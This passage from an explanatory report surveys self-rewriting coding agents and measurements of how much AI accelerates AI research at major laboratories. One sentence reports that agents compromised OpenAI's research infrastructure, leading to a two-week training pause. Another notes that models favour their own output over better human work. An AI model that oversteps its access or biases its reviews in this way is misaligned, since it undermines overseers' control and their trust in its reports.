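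This result is surprising because ELITE never measured whether its agents had become better at their work. The language model's judgement about code was enough to improve them, much as Turing had expected that an experimenter who could find the cause of a weakness would do better than blind mutation. But without tests to check that the code worked, the final score was 59.4%, slightly below the starting score.

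### Do the gains level off?

The experiments used different models and tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable:

| System | Tasks | Start | Result | Length of run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% | 15 rounds | $7,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 20% | 50% | 80 rounds | $22,000 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 24 edits | 96 hours on 8 processors |
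| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 24 edits | 40 hours on 8 processors |
| ELITE | SWE-bench Pro | 60.0% | 85.6% | 10 generations | $8 |

The gains usually slow down. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's best score rose 21 points to 38% by round 4, then 9 points to 47% by round 9, and 6 points to 53% by round 14. Its score in individual rounds also fell to 27% twice. The agent was tested on only 50 tasks, so some of this movement is noise.

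Ren and colleagues examined one ELITE run more closely by testing its agents after the run finished. The first accepted change raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. The other four together added only five points, and two of them made the agent worse. Only one of the last four generations produced a change that passed the checks.

Gains slowed less when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established agent, and used the stronger model Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted change, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six. A large first jump may therefore mostly reflect obvious faults in the original scaffold.

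Robeyns and colleagues found a clearer limit when they tested their agent on competition mathematics and difficult science questions. It averaged 76% at the start and hardly improved. The reasoning model inside it, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% on the same two tests without the agent. The agent often just passed the question to that model, and the researchers suspect that some of its additions interrupted the model's own reasoning. When a model already does well alone, a scaffold may have few obstacles left to remove.

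Perry's program stalled after two or three rounds, but the newer agents have kept improving for longer. This fits Yudkowsky's explanation that Perry's program had used up the only kinds of improvement it could make, since a language model can suggest almost any technique that programmers have written about. A fixed language model may also run out of useful suggestions, but much later. Nobody has shown when that happens, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving beyond 80 rounds.

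### Do they carry over to other tasks and models?

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether an improver that GPT-4 had developed over four rounds on the hidden-rule problem also worked on five other problems. It beat the original improver on all five. The score rose from 21% to 75% on one logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem of assigning facilities to locations.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent, whose scaffold had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also worked with a different model. When Zhang and colleagues substituted the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. The newer model had done no better than the old one with the original scaffold, so poor tools had kept it from using its extra ability. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred much less well, improving the scores of both Claude models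 by little more than one point.

The agents also had mixed results on tasks they hadn't evolved on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the one that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent.

Ren and colleagues provide the best comparison, because all three of their systems began with the same agent and the same model:

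| Agent, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel machines had used their results on the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search. They gained over 26 points there and almost nothing elsewhere. These figures are averages of three runs, so bad luck probably doesn't explain them. Ren and colleagues suggest that repeated selection on the same tasks can favour changes that help only on those tasks. When they let a version of ELITE choose the copy with the best task score, it reached 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but only 62% on Polyglot, which was below the original agent's score.

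This can't fully explain the big gains on SWE-bench Pro, because ELITE gained 25.6 points there without using any of the benchmark's tasks in its search. The original scaffold was probably a poor fit for SWE-bench Pro in ways an agent could see from the code.

The Mendel Gödel Machine's gains carried over better to other benchmarks and models. Its Polyglot agent improved from 16.7% to 26.7% on SWE-bench Pro and from 41.7% to 55.0% on a multi-language version of SWE-bench. Its SWE-bench scaffold raised one DeepSeek model's score from 50.0% to 66.7% and another's from 45% to 75%. Self-rewriting agents can find general improvements, but a higher score on the tasks that guided the search is poor evidence that an agent has found one.

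### Does each improvement make the next one easier to find?

It was never clear whether the later versions of Perry's program were better at finding improvements than the original. Zhang and colleagues tested roughly the same question for the Darwin Gödel Machine by running it with the original agent making every change, while the archive grew as usual.

That version rose from 20% to 39% on SWE-bench, and the full system reached 50%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't require the agent to improve itself. The remaining 11 points are evidence that better agents made better changes, although the full run also cost more than twice as much. On Polyglot, that version scored 28% and the full system 38%. The full system averaged 40.7% in three repeated Polyglot runs, with little variation, so the difference is probably real.

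In the full system, 51% of the agents produced could still edit code. The share was 32.5% both when the original agent made all the changes and when agents changed themselves without an archive of earlier versions. Self-modification seems to help mainly when the system can return to an earlier version after a mistake.

Improvements can also get in the way of later ones. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that their agent's first ideas strongly influenced what it tried next. If it began with a poor idea, such as storing copies of open files, it often went on to suggest variations of that idea.

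The Darwin Gödel Machine relied on its agents using the same skill, writing code, both for the tests and to change themselves. Getting better at one task could therefore help with the other. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own scaffold. The instructions for finding improvements were fixed.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, and lets the agent edit both. On Polyglot, the resulting system gained about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. It did better than that system at reviewing research papers and at designing the scores used to teach robots a task. The agents' edits included adding a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

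Zhang and colleagues then moved agents evolved on paper reviewing and robotics to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. These agents were still good at producing better graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the part of each agent that makes improvements, rather than the part that reviewed papers or worked on robotics.

The hyperagents give the clearest evidence of recursive self-improvement from any of these systems, because they learned ways of working that helped with a subject they had not practised. EURISKO's rule against changing AND to OR also improved its later changes, but it concerned only one kind of mistake. People still chose the hyperagents' tasks and scoring method, and in the main experiments the rule for picking parents was also fixed. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, in which gains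 come faster and faster.

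## Does code written by AI speed up AI research?

The hyperagents and their predecessors rewrote their scaffolds but did not change the language model. At the companies that train language models, agents also help to build the next model. They write and debug the training code, monitor the training runs and build tests for the trained model. If the next model is better at this work, it can help more with the one after it. People still choose what to try and what to keep, but this wider loop can speed up AI research even if no system improves itself unaided.

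### What the laboratories measured

OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for research tasks that OpenAI's staff handed to coding agents. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates varied widely by type of work. The table's figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article about the report.

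| Task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

OpenAI had described its method two months earlier in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In the six months before that report, a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

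Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise doesn't only reflect better models. People may also have learned what agents are good at, as The Rundown AI points out in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But according to the September report, researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would tend to lower the success rate. OpenAI's figures don't separate these two opposing effects.

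An agent with a 46% success rate can save a lot of time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start from scratch if the attempt has failed. Delegating then saves an average of 11 minutes at the March success rate of 23%, and 53 minutes at the October rate of 46%. If checking takes an hour, delegating loses 19 minutes at the March rate and saves 23 at the October rate. Checking may well take that long, since TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* mentions that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

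Anthropic measured how much of its research AI does, not how often agents succeed. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three figures laboratories could publish. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at that level, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

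This index gives more weight to tasks that take people longer. Some of the ratings come from Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is a reason for caution, although they concern who did the work and not how good it was. The 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things, so they can't be used to compare how much each company has automated. Google's figure for AlphaEvolve, a 1% cut in Gemini's training time, measures something else, the effect of a single improvement.

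### What faster coding does for a whole project

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 4 days and the whole project takes 64, making the project only about 1.56 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other work would take 60 days, so the project could be at most about 1.67 times as fast. Brooks used the same reasoning in 1986.

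Something similar seems to have happened in the software industry. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. In the 100-day project, coding 2.8 times as fast would let a team finish about 35% more projects, which is close to the rise in releases. Such a large difference between code and releases therefore needn't be surprising, though this doesn't prove that coding takes 40% of the work in real companies.

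Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an even bigger rise in code, with the company's typical engineer merging eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Code review has also become a bottleneck at the company, because people can no longer keep up with the code Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

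Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and used several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. This is higher than the limit of 1.67 in the 100-day project, but that example assumes a fixed amount of coding. When coding takes less effort, researchers may write programs that weren't worthwhile before, such as extra experiments or better tools.

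Kwa's argument is weakest in its assumption about code quality. If agents need twice as many lines as people to do the same job, the increase in useful code is fourfold. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

To replace a researcher, a model also has to do more than write code. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

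On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it risky to let them review each other. Epoch studies AI and doesn't train large models as OpenAI does, but researchers at both have to choose questions and recognize important results.

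### Ideas, experiments and computing power

OpenAI's researchers described a similar weakness. In the September report, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. For the November report, OpenAI asked where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September.

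The answers had started to change for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own, but it only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

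A good idea also needs testing, which takes time and computing power. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the training run may still take days, and a company has a limited number of chips. By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown considerably, so agents don't explain the whole increase.

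Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a simple formula for how these inputs combine:

research progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. If labour doubles while computing power stays the same, progress is only 1.46 times as fast. With ten times the labour, it is about 3.5 times as fast. The formula is less strict than the 100-day project because extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Its exponents are estimates, and nobody knows whether they would still hold with hundreds of times as much labour.

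Safety concerns can also slow research. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The working weeks its researchers recorded on safety and alignment also rose 77% between January and September, partly because people moved there from other projects.

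### Is AI research already going faster?

People who use these tools think the tools make them much faster, but their estimates vary widely. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

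In a more revealing survey, OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. If they considered this an even trade, they thought 60 people with agents could do the work of 100 without them, which would make each person about 1.67 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but this gain is much smaller than the estimates in Anthropic's polls.

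A controlled experiment would be better than any survey, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR had been timing developers on tasks with and without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, so the measured speedup would be too low. Other developers ran several agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell how long they spent on each task.

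Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve instead of studying individual workers. METR did this at Anthropic, with about 11 weeks of access to internal data and unreleased models. It concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI was speeding up the company's research. Scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

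Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the 100-day project, faster coding can't produce that speedup by itself. Agents would also have to shorten the other work slightly, which they could do by monitoring training runs and answering technical questions.

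This is the best evidence so far that the wider loop is working, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The index may also overstate overall progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best.

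On OpenAI's own version of the index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the leading models since the end of 2024. This difference is smaller than the change METR found for Anthropic, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has accelerated less. The two periods overlap, and the comparison is with the whole industry, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past.

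### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration. But laboratories also use a lot of computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their additional ideas. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

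Under Greenblatt's formula, if computing power for experiments had grown no faster than before, AI would have had to multiply the company's research labour by about 3.2 to produce a 1.9-fold speedup. If labour and computing power had received the same extra boost, a factor of 1.9 for each would have been enough. The same speedup is therefore compatible with very different estimates of how much the agents contribute.

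If Tadepalli is right, AI could still be part of the explanation, since better agents may be why the company bought more computing power. But it is far easier to add agents than chips. If the speedup depended on both, it will be harder to repeat than if it had depended on agents alone.

New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved roughly two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models probably explain some of the industry's acceleration since 2023, but less of Anthropic's since October 2025, because laboratories were already building them during METR's earlier period.

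### Will the loop keep accelerating?

METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the investigation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues with much less hesitation in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that extending the trend would bring fully automated self-improvement in less than a year. He accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that a bottleneck may appear. He also notes that forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt, for example, predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

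The low forecasts are a good reason to take the trend seriously, but a trend that has lasted one year is weak evidence about what happens once people are no longer involved in the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes how soon AI will be able to do all of AI research from whether progress would then keep getting faster with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks METR's results make full automation look much closer, but make runaway acceleration only moderately more likely.

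Davidson divides the loop into three steps. Better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Progress accelerates only if the gains from each cycle are large enough, much like Yudkowsky's condition that each improvement must lead to more than one further improvement. Davidson finds the first step much stronger than he had expected, because a moderate rise in benchmark scores had brought a large increase in useful labour.

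Davidson is less sure about the next step. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power, which he thinks rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. This reasoning is weaker if Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments grew along with the labour. Davidson also thinks a shortage could still appear later. Some algorithms may show their benefits only in very large training runs, and no number of agents could discover those with only a little computing power.

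In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give different reasons for doubt. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a machine can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They also argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on people and organizations than on the models' abilities.

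Epoch's test supports them on open-ended work. Their argument about organizations applies less to the laboratories, which can adopt a new model before anyone else has seen it. In about five months, the amount of work OpenAI's agents did each day rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher, and several of its teams noticed fewer people coming to their help sessions. Old habits are unlikely to hold back an organization for long when it changes this quickly.

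Anthropic considers a slowdown unlikely because its measurements haven't flattened. The Decoder describes the company's other two scenarios. In one, AI does most of the work while people keep choosing the direction, so 100 employees could do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks it is currently on the path to this scenario. In the other, AI chooses the direction too.

People who expect rapid acceleration and those who doubt it therefore disagree most about research judgement. If agents learn to choose good problems as well as they have learned to write code, the main remaining limits will be computing power and the time experiments take. The pretraining researchers' experience with Codex suggests that agents have begun to learn this, but a few conversations about one model are very little evidence of how far they will get.
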